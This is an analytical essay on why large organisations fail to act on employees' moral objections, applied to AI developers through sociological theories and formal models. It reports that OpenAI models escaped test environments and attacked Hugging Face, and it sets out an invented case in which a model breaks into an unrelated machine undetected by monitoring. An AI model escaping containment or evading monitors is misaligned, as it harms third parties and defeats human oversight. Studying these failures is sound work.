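# Why large organisations fail to act on their members' moral objections, and what this implies for AI developers

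## What it means for an organisation to fail to act on a moral objection

A moral objection is a member's claim that the organisation should not do something because it is wrong or endangers others, whether or not it is legal. Large organisations often go ahead despite such objections. Sociologists, economists, psychologists and historians have studied what happens to these objections in governments, armies and engineering firms. The same question now arises at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their newest models.

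In an invented case, an engineer at an AI developer tests a model that operates a computer by itself. In one run out of forty, the model breaks into a machine unrelated to its task, and the company's monitoring software misses it. She tells her manager that the release should wait, because the owners of such machines would bear the harm and nobody has asked for their consent. The company releases the model on schedule eleven days later.

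### Five stages at which objections fail

Her objection reached at least her manager, but outsiders see only the release, which would have looked the same if the objection had stopped earlier or later. An objection can fail at five distinct stages: it may never be formed, never be spoken, be softened on its way up, be heard but outweighed, or be accepted but not carried out.

A member's moral objection may never form. An engineer who sees one odd test run in forty may file it as a bug and move on, because the evidence is ambiguous. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) sets out a model of how members come to report wrongdoing, in which an observer must first judge that the activity is wrong. People are more likely to do so when the activity conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones, and when the evidence is unambiguous.

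A member may also form a moral objection and keep it to herself. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion on which they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses, and the reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light. The interviews make it plausible that silence at work is common, but they don't measure how often people withhold moral objections. The participants were volunteers describing themselves, a single occasion was enough to be counted, and the topic they mentioned most was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which is usually not a moral issue.

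Fear is only part of why people stay quiet. Someone who feels safe may still not report if she expects no result. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of US federal employees. About 80% of respondents ranked the prospect of achieving something among their top two considerations in deciding whether to report, while about 40% ranked protection from retaliation that highly.

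Suppose she does tell her manager that the release should wait. He tells the director that there is some concern about monitoring, and the director's slide for the executives reads "monitoring: minor gaps, fix under way". Nobody has lied, but the executives don't learn that she thinks the release should wait. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down bad news when they reported upwards. People seem to do this most when they hope for promotion and distrust their superior, though the evidence on that is inconsistent.

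An objection can also reach an executive with the power to delay the release, who hears exactly what the engineer found and decides that releasing on time matters more.

The executive might instead agree with her and order a fix before release. The team that owns the monitoring software has other deadlines and falls behind schedule on the fix, but the release date doesn't change. Everyone up the chain can still truthfully say they took the concern seriously.

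The stages matter because they call for different remedies. An anonymous reporting line might help an engineer who is afraid to speak, but it does nothing when executives have already agreed with an objection and the fix never ships.

### Ignored, or weighed and rejected

Somebody with authority who hears an objection and goes ahead may have ignored it, or may have weighed it fairly and rejected it. The objector will often feel the same either way, so the difference must lie in something other than her disappointment.

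Medical ethicists have worked on a version of this problem, because health services must refuse some treatments to people who sincerely believe they should have them. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, explains the approach that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for such decisions, which they call accountability for reasonableness. It separates a *right* decision, the morally correct one, from a *legitimate* decision, one that an appropriate decision-maker reached in an appropriate way. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for legitimacy:

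1. The public can find out the reasons for the decision.
2. Fair-minded people who want terms they can all justify to one another would accept those reasons as relevant.
3. People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can revise it, when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Some voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other conditions hold.

One can look for three things in a company's response to an internal objection: a named decision-maker, reasons, and a condition that would change the answer. Suppose the head of research writes back to the engineer that the decision is his, and that he is releasing the model because a second monitor, which her test left out, caught the intrusion. He adds that he will withdraw the model if she can show him an intrusion that gets past both monitors. She may still think he is wrong, but his reason addresses her claim, and she knows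 whom to argue with and what to test next. If he had only thanked her for speaking up and assured her that the company takes safety seriously, she could not have told whether anyone had considered her objection.

The reply still doesn't meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions, which require reasons that the public can see. A private memo gives reasons only to the engineer, and most of the people at risk are outside the company.

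Something close to the invented case seems to have happened at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report syndicated by DT Next, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new precautions followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

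The executives did reply to the objection, so the headline's word "ignored" is not quite exact. But according to this account, they cited the schedule, did not address whether the monitoring was good enough, and named no finding that would have made the tests wait. That looks much more like brushing an objection aside than fairly rejecting it. The account rests on unnamed staff and on messages the newspaper saw, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. DT Next also reports that OpenAI later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised, so objections there do not always fail.

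Whether an objection was right and whether the organisation weighed it fairly are separate questions. The later attack is evidence that the employees were right to worry about monitoring, but to judge whether the executives weighed that worry fairly, we have to look at their reply. Nyrup gives the example of a fair trial that ends in "not guilty", where one can accept the verdict as legitimate and still believe the defendant should have been convicted. Conversely, a dictator may do the right thing by donating food in a famine. So a company can give an objection a fair hearing and still make a terrible mistake, or it can ignore an objection that was mistaken all along. However, if a procedure keeps producing abhorrent results, people have reason to doubt the procedure.

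A company could follow these steps and still cheat. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*, a study of an Israeli committee that published its transcripts late, argues that publishing reasons is worthwhile only while the topic is still live. If the reasons reach the engineer after the release, she can no longer act on them. The study also takes up an older complaint that the term "fair-minded" leaves open who decides which people qualify. In interviews with past and present committee members, the main argument against giving seats to patient organisations was that their representatives would be biased. An executive could exclude safety staff from a decision on the same grounds.

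### The case for overruling members

Organisations routinely overrule their members, and often they should, partly because members' objections conflict. Some of the insiders in Mills's report think the problem of controlling the most advanced models is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new ones. People in and around the companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An executive who acts on any one of these views overrules the people who hold another.

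Giving every member a veto would not work either. If each person in a company of 1,000 has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging a harmless release intolerable, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Colleagues talk to each other, so real judgements are not independent, but a large organisation with universal vetoes would still do very little. Nyrup argues similarly that in public health one intransigent person should not be able to deprive everybody else of a significant good. He is equally wary of pure majority rule. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists at first resisted the reporting of infections by name because they had reason to fear discrimination that most people did not face. Whoever decides ought to respond to a reason like that, even if it does not change the decision.

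Managers may also know more. Near and Miceli observe that what looks illegitimate to an objector can seem perfectly correct to an organisation's leaders, because one side applies different decision rules or has additional information. Our engineer knows her forty runs but may know nothing of another team's safeguard or the consequences of a delay. This is a good argument when information reaches executives unaltered. When subordinates soften it on the way up, an executive may have the broader picture and still lack the one fact the engineer was trying to pass on.

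The remaining argument is that nobody elected the employees to decide for the public. Roberts, writing on dissent in public service, describes an "ethic of neutrality", under which career officials carry out their orders or, if they cannot do so for ethical reasons, resign. This has some force in a democracy, because the orders come from people who answer to voters. It applies poorly to a private company, because nobody elected the chief executive either. At an AI developer, the argument supports deferring to legislatures and regulators on matters they have settled. On other matters, the executive is as unelected as the employee, and has to justify overruling the employee by greater knowledge or by the need for somebody to decide.

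Managers do need the authority to turn down objections. Near and Miceli warn that an organisation which condones challenges to its managers' right to decide may slide into chaos, even though the challengers may bring it valuable information. But such arguments only support letting managers say no, not letting them do so without giving reasons.

### One complaint, three kinds of claim

A technical warning is a claim about how something works or will fail. A report of lawbreaking is a claim that the organisation is breaking the law. People can make either without raising a moral objection. For example, an engineer may report faulty monitoring and have no opinion about the release. Many moral objections also concern legal conduct.

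One email can make all three kinds of claim. Suppose the engineer writes that the monitor misses intrusions, that this would harm strangers, and that the company has falsely assured customers in writing that it tested the monitor. Engineers will handle the first claim and close it when they ship a patch. Lawyers will review the assurance to customers and may conclude that no statute applies. Both groups may do their work honestly, and yet quite possibly nobody at the company has the job of answering the claim that it should not expose strangers to this danger. The kind of claim also matters for the engineer herself, since her legal protection often depends on it.

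The OpenAI emails show how the labels can shift. The two employees wrote about test procedure, which sounds technical, but the reason to monitor a model that can attack other people's computers is to keep people from getting hurt. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the subject of the lawsuit is close to what the two employees raised as a matter of monitoring.

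### Voice, exit, whistleblowing and retaliation

The economist Albert Hirschman used the term "voice" for trying to change an organisation from within by speaking up. "Exit" means leaving it, silently or in public protest. The engineer used voice when she went to her manager. If she resigns after the release without telling anyone why, she is using exit, but her employer may learn nothing from it.

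Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. It is internal if that person is inside the organisation, and external if the report goes to a regulator, a court or the public. This is close to the definition in Near and Miceli, who cover "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" and count former members as well as current ones. Other writers use narrower definitions. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* reserves the word for people who go to someone they are not authorised to contact, and some of the scholars whom Near and Miceli discuss count only reports to outsiders. Under these narrower definitions, an engineer who uses her company's own reporting line is not a whistleblower. The broad definition suits AI developers better because it includes warnings like the OpenAI emails, which went to the company's own executives.

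Retaliation means punishing a person for speaking up. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, mentions demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison. Leaving someone out of meetings also counts, and is much harder to prove.

Some people's jobs include raising objections. At an AI developer, they include the internal safety team, the staff whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the developer's models. Auditors and ombudsmen are in the same position. Near and Miceli note that employers may officially require these staff to report wrongdoing but unofficially press them to keep quiet. They mention an auditor at the US Defense Department who claimed that his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported that a contractor was overcharging for aircraft parts. Such a job makes it more likely that somebody will form an objection and voice it, but does not by itself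 give anyone the power to stop a release.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Sociological theories describe patterns that recur across organisations and offer reasons why they should. They do not tell us how common a pattern is.

A formal model can prove that a bad outcome follows from stated assumptions, such as a group producing a result that every member opposes. The proof does not establish whether a particular company meets those assumptions.

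Experimenters can isolate a cause because they vary one thing and hold the rest constant. But they mostly study strangers, over a short time and with little at stake, so the size of an effect may not carry over to someone's career.

Surveys and interviews with real employees pick up silences that leave no written record, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

Archives preserve what objectors wrote at the time and the answers they received. They over-represent eminent people and written objections.

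Official inquiries into accidents can often compel testimony and reconstruct who knew what, sometimes hour by hour. But they follow disasters, so they rarely examine cases where managers overruled a warning and no harm followed. Anyone who reads only inquiries will therefore overestimate how reckless it is to overrule a warning.

Recent cases at AI developers are the most relevant to what those companies should do, but they are also the least well documented. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed staff, leaked messages and company spokespeople.

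Laws and company policies show what protection people have on paper, but finding out whether people dare to use it, and what happens to them when they do, requires other evidence.

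## Sociological theories of how organisations absorb dissent

Sociologists, psychologists, economists and political theorists have explained how an organisation can stay unchanged despite its members' moral objections. The six theories below mostly concern different stages of an objection. Depending on which of them are right, protecting people from retaliation should help a good deal or very little.

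### How people come to see no moral problem

The psychologist Albert Bandura began from the fact that most people have moral standards and reproach themselves for breaking them. In work from the 1980s and 1990s he argued that self-reproach restrains people only when something activates it, and that people have dependable ways of keeping it switched off. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways of doing it, in four groups:

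1. People change how the conduct looks. They justify it by a higher purpose, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse.
2. They obscure who is acting, by pointing to an authority who gave the order or by spreading responsibility across a group.
3. They ignore or play down the harm.
4. They change how the victims look, by denying their humanity or by blaming them.

Suppose a colleague of our engineer sees the same test run. He calls the break-in "out-of-scope behaviour" and remembers that a competitor tests less and that the release manager makes the decision anyway. All of this may be true, but by the end he no longer has an objection, so a reporting line wouldn't help.

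People can also lose sight of a moral problem without making excuses. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a preprint about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, uses the older idea of "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing moral considerations because they are busy with goals like growth or beating competitors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept warning signs as ordinary because earlier ones did no visible harm.

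Bandura's list includes moral justification, but a higher purpose sometimes does justify a harm. An executive who releases a model because doctors will save lives with it may be morally disengaging, or he may be right. A defender of Bandura could answer that we should check whether the executive reasons consistently. If he would reject the same argument from a competitor, he probably isn't weighing it fairly. This test helps us judge his reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether the release is wrong.

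People may also act first and find the excuse later, in which case the excuse didn't cause the act. Researchers can partly deal with this by measuring how readily people accept such excuses before they face the choice. Someone who invents an excuse after one release can also use it before the next.

### Why staff stay silent together

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, two of the researchers behind the interviews with 40 employees described earlier, had already published a theory of why silence spreads through a whole workplace. Their theory, set out in "Organizational Silence" (2000), begins with managers, many of whom fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Some also believe, often without saying so, that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that management knows best, and that agreement is healthy and dissent is not.

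Managers who believe these things keep decisions at the top, create few ways for staff to send bad news upwards, and react badly when they hear it. As staff talk to one another, they come to share a belief that raising problems is useless, dangerous, or both. Morrison and Milliken call this a climate of silence. The managers hear very little and go on making decisions without information that their own staff have.

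People keep quiet because of what they hear from colleagues, even when nobody has ever punished them. A new engineer might hear over lunch what happened to the last person who questioned a launch date. She then never raises a concern herself, so she doesn't find out whether her own manager would have listened.

The shared beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it is useless call for different remedies. If a company credibly stops punishing people who speak up, the belief that it is dangerous should fade, though perhaps slowly, since staff keep retelling stories of past punishment. The belief that it is useless will last until staff see an objection change something. The 1981 survey of US federal employees suggested that this sense of futility may keep people silent at least as much as fear does.

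Theories about what people don't say are hard to test. A quiet team may be frightened, or it may have nothing to complain about. Confidential interviews can separate the two, because frightened people will often tell an outsider what they kept from their boss. It is harder to tell whether a whole company has one climate. If staff mostly learn from their immediate boss, one company could contain many climates, and a policy from headquarters would work in some teams and fail in others.

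### Speaking up or leaving

Someone who sees a problem can also leave. Hirschman examined this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which he wrote partly to explain why the Nigerian railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. He argued that the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to trucks. The railway could draw on public money, so their departure didn't hurt it enough to force an improvement.

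We can write a simplified version of his argument for an employee. Let *V* be how much a changed decision would be worth to her, *p* the chance that speaking up changes it, and *c* what speaking up costs her, including any retaliation. She speaks if *pV* is greater than *c*. Let *E* be the value of her best job elsewhere compared with her present one, and *L* her loyalty, meaning her attachment to the organisation. If she is willing to speak, she stays when

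*pV* − *c* + *L* > *E*.

If speaking isn't worth it, she can still stay and keep quiet, as long as *L* is greater than *E*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 10%, *c* is 5 and *L* is 10. Staying and speaking is then worth 15 to her, so she leaves for an outside offer worth 20. If the company protects her from retaliation and *c* falls to 2, staying is worth 18 and she still leaves. If the company instead becomes twice as likely to heed her, staying is worth 25 and she stays. With other numbers, protection could be enough to keep her, but this example shows why protection alone may not keep a critic whom the company never heeds.

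In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty delays exit, which gives members more time to seek change through voice. He thought loyal members were also more likely to speak up, because they care more about the organisation and look harder for ways to influence it. A credible threat to leave makes their objections more effective. Voice may therefore be weak when members cannot leave, or when they leave so easily that nobody stays to object.

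Easy exit does particular damage when an organisation's best critics also have the best alternatives. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to a private school when the public one declines, though they would also have fought hardest to improve it. The same could happen to an internal safety team. Suppose three of its ten members would press an objection against resistance, and other employers most want to hire those same three. If two of them leave after losing an argument, only one person will press the next objection, even though the company has silenced nobody.

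Leaving also does not let a person escape some harms. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and an engineer who resigns over a dangerous model still lives in a world with that model. Hirschman saw that such a person may become less willing to leave as things get worse, because she believes somebody has to stay and prevent the worst. The former US official James Thomson had described a similar temptation, the effectiveness trap, in which people stay silent now to keep their influence for a later occasion.

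Hirschman later corrected his book's assumption that voice is a cost people try to minimise. In a 1980 article with the same main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that the protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him that people sometimes seek out voice because it is fulfilling. In the terms above, *c* can be negative. Some employees will then object even when they have almost no chance of winning, and a manager who sees only a cost-benefit calculation will fail to predict them.

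Loyalty is the hardest part of the theory to measure, partly because people use the word differently. *Extending the Hirschman Model*, an article on consumer dissatisfaction, argues that Hirschman meant something different by loyalty than most readers do. For instance, Encyclopedia.com's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes a loyal customer as one who waits patiently for the product to improve. By that definition, an employee who never objects to anything could be extremely loyal. A researcher who measures loyalty by how long people stay also can't use it to explain why they stay.

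Researchers can test other parts of the theory without measuring loyalty. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model in which voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets, where customers have few other firms to turn to, and tests it with tweets sent to major US airlines. This is useful evidence about customers, but unlike an airline passenger, an employee who complains may risk her career.

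### How an objection changes on its way up

The sociologist Robert Jackall spent years among corporate managers to find out how bureaucracy shapes people's sense of right and wrong. He argues that because many people contribute to a large company's results, it is often hard to say what any one manager achieved. A manager's chances of promotion therefore depend heavily on whether his boss, and patrons further up, trust him and find him comfortable to work with, so he learns to watch them for cues about what they want.

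The cues are often vague, which suits the people who give them. *Moral mazes* (Jackall, 1988) describes a boss who asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then keeps telling him he can do better until he has worked out the details of the solution the boss wanted from the start. The boss gets his solution without knowing exactly what damage it involves, which Jackall says spares him "guilty knowledge". Superiors leave the details to their subordinates, take the credit, and pass down the blame when something fails. A former vice-president told Jackall that what is right in the corporation is what the person above you wants from you.

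In such a company, our engineer's objection would probably change as managers passed it up the hierarchy. A summary of *Moral Mazes* describes managers translating moral issues into practical and public relations concerns. Her claim that the company is exposing strangers to danger without their consent might become a warning that the monitoring gap could cause bad press. Her manager may believe he is helping by putting it in terms that executives take seriously. But the company can respond to that warning by planning how to handle the press, without fixing the monitoring gap.

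Warnings are also weakest when they come early. America's Network (1999), a telecoms trade magazine, retells Jackall's story of a chemical company that put off $6 million of maintenance until the equipment exploded and caused a $150 million disaster. One manager defended the delay by saying that making a decision ahead of its time "risks political catastrophe". After the explosion, another said with relief that the decision had made itself. If a manager spends $6 million to prevent an accident, others can see the spending but not the benefit. If he waits, the accident may never happen, or it may happen under his successor.

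A company may not learn much even from a disaster. Jackall describes a failed industrial process that lost close to $50 million. The research staff said the process had worked on an experimental scale and blamed the engineers who built it, while the engineers blamed the researchers for a badly conceived idea. If each department can protect itself like this, the company may never establish whose warning it should have listened to.

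Jackall also discusses Brady, an accountant who lost his job after reporting financial irregularities that turned out to involve top executives. When Jackall described the case to other managers, many thought Brady had been foolish to go around his boss and force people to know things they preferred not to know. These managers had nothing to gain from the cover-up and were applying rules they had learned in their own companies.

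A few American firms in the 1980s are a narrow basis for a theory of bureaucracy. In *Moral Mazes Redux*, Jackall (2009) counts 13 large organisations in his fieldwork, in government as well as business, but that is still few cases for a general claim. In the book, he says that managers' experiences resonate with those of people in academia, medicine, science and politics. This makes the pattern more plausible elsewhere but doesn't show how common it is. A better defence is that we can use his argument to predict where the pattern will be weaker. Managers should depend less on their patrons where a company can trace results to individuals. So if an AI developer sets a clear pass mark for a safety test before running it, his account implies that managers will find it harder to play down a failure when they report it to their superiors.

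### Safety departments that leave the work alone

An objection can reach an organisation's leaders intact, win their agreement, and still have no effect. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained how this can happen without anyone lying. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, programmes and policies, from what people do day to day. They argue that organisations often adopt formal structures because everyone expects a proper organisation to have them, and not, as is usually assumed, because the structures coordinate the work.

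Meyer and Rowan call society's expectations about how organisations should be structured "myths", though the beliefs needn't be false. Once laws, professions and public opinion had formed around safety and pollution, for example, organisations added safety and environmental programmes. A company with the expected departments finds it easier to borrow money and to answer a charge of negligence, whether or not the departments work well. Meyer and Rowan include safety departments among the units that organisations value without knowing whether those units contribute measurably to output.

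General rules can conflict with particular tasks. Safety reviews take time, for example, and a standard review may suit an unusual product badly. Close inspection would put these conflicts on record and embarrass the organisation, so it lets its formal structure diverge from its actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate work to professionals and don't look closely at it. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count as successful when they treat patients, whether or not they cure them. A safety department could similarly report how many reviews it completed without checking how many changed a product.

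This works because people assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan write that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". The safety staff may be sincere, and the chief executive may be proud of them. The safety staff could promise our engineer a fix in good faith while another group sets the release date under a procedure that never lets an open safety item delay a release. Thomson saw something similar happen to individual objectors in government, who were given a recognised place in the discussion while the decisions stayed the same. He called this the domestication of dissent.

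Outside checks can fail in the same way. Meyer and Rowan observe that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies often accept an organisation's credentials without inspecting its work, because doing so is easier and more stable. A regulator that asks only whether a company has a safety committee will learn almost nothing about whether the committee can stop a release.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* applies this argument to AI developers. The preprint examines how ethical review loses authority inside a company while remaining in place, which it distinguishes from "ethics washing", where a company tries to look ethical to outsiders. It proposes that review could lose authority if reviewers can only advise, if faster development leaves them no time, or if responsibility is split among engineering, legal, policy and product teams. Investigators could check for these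 conditions at a particular company by asking who can delay a launch, how many days pass between a safety review and the release, and how often a review has changed the release date.

Meyer and Rowan expect an organisation's formal structure to decouple from its work when its results are hard to appraise, as in schools, research units and government agencies. Where customers can easily judge the output, they say, the two have to stay aligned. Without this limit, the theory could seem impossible to disprove, because a company with no safety department would be neglecting safety and a company with one would have a merely ceremonial department. If the theory is right, decoupling at AI developers should shrink as outsiders get better at measuring how dangerous a model is. If outsiders could measure the danger well and safety departments still had no influence, we would need another explanation.

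Companies might all have similar safety departments because society expects them to, or because they all face the same technical danger, so the similarity alone doesn't show why the departments exist. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of research since 1977, criticises many researchers for reversing cause and effect. They treated similarity between organisations as the reason ideas spread, but in the original theory it was a result of that spread.

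Meyer and Rowan also decline to say whether decoupling is bad overall. They think it may make organisations more effective in the long run by binding people to act in good faith. For example, a company might set up a safety team for show but hire people who take the team's mission seriously and gradually win real influence, though this depends on those people staying.

### When nobody owns the decision

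An objection also needs someone with the authority to accept it. But when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson argues that both responses distort what responsibility means. A minister may not have known what her department was doing, and if everyone is equally to blame, the official who warned against a policy is as guilty as the one who pushed it through.

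Thompson prefers to ask whether each person's actions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely. Officials have familiar excuses on both points, such as that someone else would have done it anyway, that they didn't know, or that they had no choice. Thompson wants us to examine when such excuses reduce a person's responsibility.

His theory is about assigning blame, so it doesn't directly predict that objections will fail. But the same division of work could defeat one. Suppose the engineer takes her objection to the head of monitoring, who says he improves the monitor and doesn't control the release. The release manager says she checks whether each team has signed off, and the monitoring team has. The executive says he relied on both of them. Each describes their own job correctly, but nobody has decided whether the company may expose strangers to this danger.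 Each may also think that refusing would achieve nothing, because someone else would approve the release. Social scientists use the term "pivotality" for the chance that one person's choice changes the outcome.

Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that writers on the subject are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short "in principle". In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the engineer's company looks fragmented. The head of monitoring is responsible for a monitor that misses intrusions, the release manager for accepting a sign-off without asking what it covered, and the executive for never checking whether anyone had weighed the risk to strangers.

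Thompson could accept much of this, since he also thinks we can hold individuals responsible. He disagrees more fundamentally with people who want to hold groups responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* presents their argument that some serious harms are the product of the whole group, and that it is unclear how we could prevent them if we never held the group responsible. The two approaches are compatible for an AI developer, since a court could fine the company and the company could still name one person who must answer each objection.

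### Whether protection from retaliation would help

The six theories imply different things about a company that forbids retaliation and enforces the ban.

| Theory | Where objections mainly fail | Likely effect of protection | What should help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandura | They never form | Little, because people who see no wrong have nothing to report | Plain descriptions of the harm and of who would suffer it |
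| Morrison and Milliken | Staff never voice them | Some, if fear matters more than futility | Decisions that visibly change after an objection |
| Hirschman | Staff never voice them, or the objector leaves | Some, because speaking costs less | A better chance of changing the decision |
| Jackall | Managers soften or outweigh them | Little, because bosses still control trust and promotion | A route to the top that avoids the objector's own managers |
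| Meyer and Rowan | The organisation accepts them and does not act | Very little, and the policy itself may become ceremonial | Inspection of what happened after each objection |
| Thompson | People hear them, but nobody has to decide | Little | A named person who must decide |

Because these predictions differ, a company's records can help tell the theories apart. If the company enforces a ban on retaliation and reports rise and decisions change, fear was probably a large part of the problem. If reports rise but releases go ahead as before, Jackall, Meyer and Rowan, or Thompson look more convincing. If reports don't rise, confidential interviews could show whether people see a problem but think speaking up is useless, as Morrison and Milliken would suggest, or see no problem, as Bandura would.

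Several of the theories may be true at once, and then a good remedy can look like a failure. If an objection had a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages, about 3% of objections would get through them all. If the company completely fixed one stage, that would double to about 6%. Someone who looked only at outcomes might conclude that the fix was worthless, because 94% of objections still failed.

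Those percentages are invented, and the theories can't provide real ones. The available case studies don't help much either. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* chose its four companies partly because they had documented controversies, and it relied on public sources, which would probably not record an objection that quietly delayed a launch. Meyer and Rowan recognised that their argument needed testing. They suggested experiments such as giving managers descriptions of different environments and seeing whether those who faced more social expectations would put less effort into monitoring the work.

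## Formal models: how people can produce an outcome they oppose

Members of an organisation can bring about something most of them oppose even if nobody punishes objectors or hides information. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have used formal models to show how. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a source.

### When someone else would do it anyway

Suppose our engineer is one of eight people who can switch off a safeguard that is holding up a release. If at least one of them does it, outsiders suffer 8 units of harm, and a second or third person doing it adds nothing. Each of the other seven agrees to do it with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Her own agreement makes a difference only if all seven refuse, which happens with probability

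(1 − *p*)⁷.

At *p* = 0.3, the probability that the other seven all refuse is 0.7⁷, or about 0.082, so by agreeing she adds only 8 × 0.082, or about 0.66 units of expected harm. If each of the eight had instead controlled a separate safeguard against 1 unit of harm, her agreement would have caused a full unit. Agreeing therefore looks less harmful in the group than alone. But if each of the eight agrees with probability 0.3, the harm occurs with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94.

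In about four-fifths of the cases where the harm occurs, at least two people have agreed, so each of them can truthfully say that it would have happened even if they had refused.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, call this excuse "replacement logic", and they model how it spreads before testing it in an experiment with mice. Let the benefit of agreeing be 1, let *c* be the moral cost a person attaches to the harm, and let *q* be the probability that her choice decides the outcome. If she agrees, she gets 1 − *c*. If she refuses, the harm still occurs with probability 1 − *q*, so she expects −(1 − *q*)*c*. She agrees when

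*c* ≤ 1/*q*.

Someone deciding alone has *q* = 1 and agrees only if the benefit is at least as large as the moral cost. Suppose 30% of staff would agree even if deciding alone. If the others expect them to agree, *q* falls to 0.082, and anyone whose moral cost is up to 12 times the benefit will also agree. If that brings the share who agree to 60%, *q* falls to about 0.0016 and the limit rises to about 610 times the benefit. Falk and colleagues call this process "moral unraveling". In their model, the people who reliably resist it follow a rule against the act regardless of what others do.

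Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, went to prison for his part in concealing the company's losses. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

The excuse is sound as a claim about consequences only if the same harm would have happened at about the same time and refusing would have done no other good. People probably overestimate how often this is true. A replacement takes time to find, may be worse at the job, and may refuse as well. Even when the claim is true, it shows only that refusing would not have reduced the harm. Someone who believes she shouldn't take part in harming strangers still has a reason to refuse. The excuse is also no defence for the executive who let any one of eight people switch off the safeguard.

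If the executive had instead required all eight to agree, the reasoning would reverse, and the engineer's refusal would matter more the surer she was that the others would agree. If each of the other seven independently agrees with probability 0.9, her refusal decides the outcome with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The drawback is that any of the eight could also block a harmless release by mistake.

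The assumption that people choose independently is the one most likely to fail in a workplace. Colleagues talk, and seeing one person refuse may change what others do. If our engineer refuses openly and this lowers *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that the other seven all refuse rises from 0.082 to 0.48. Her refusal then prevents about 3.8 units of expected harm, nearly six times as much as a silent refusal would.

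### Waiting for others to speak first

The effect of one open refusal depends on who else will refuse once they see it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes. He expects untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones because being one of only a few strikers is more dangerous for teachers without tenure.

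Suppose 100 employees oppose a release, and each will say so publicly once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise by only 0.01, but nobody would follow the first speaker, and 99 people who oppose the release would stay silent.

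An executive who hears that single objection will probably conclude that the rest of the staff are content. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which all 100 people have a threshold of 1. Each person would act if one other person did, but nobody will act first.

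In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r* be the share who have spoken so far. In the next round the share who have spoken is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter shows that small changes in *F* can greatly change the outcome, even when thresholds follow a bell curve. With 100 people and an average threshold of 25, about six people act if the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is slightly above.

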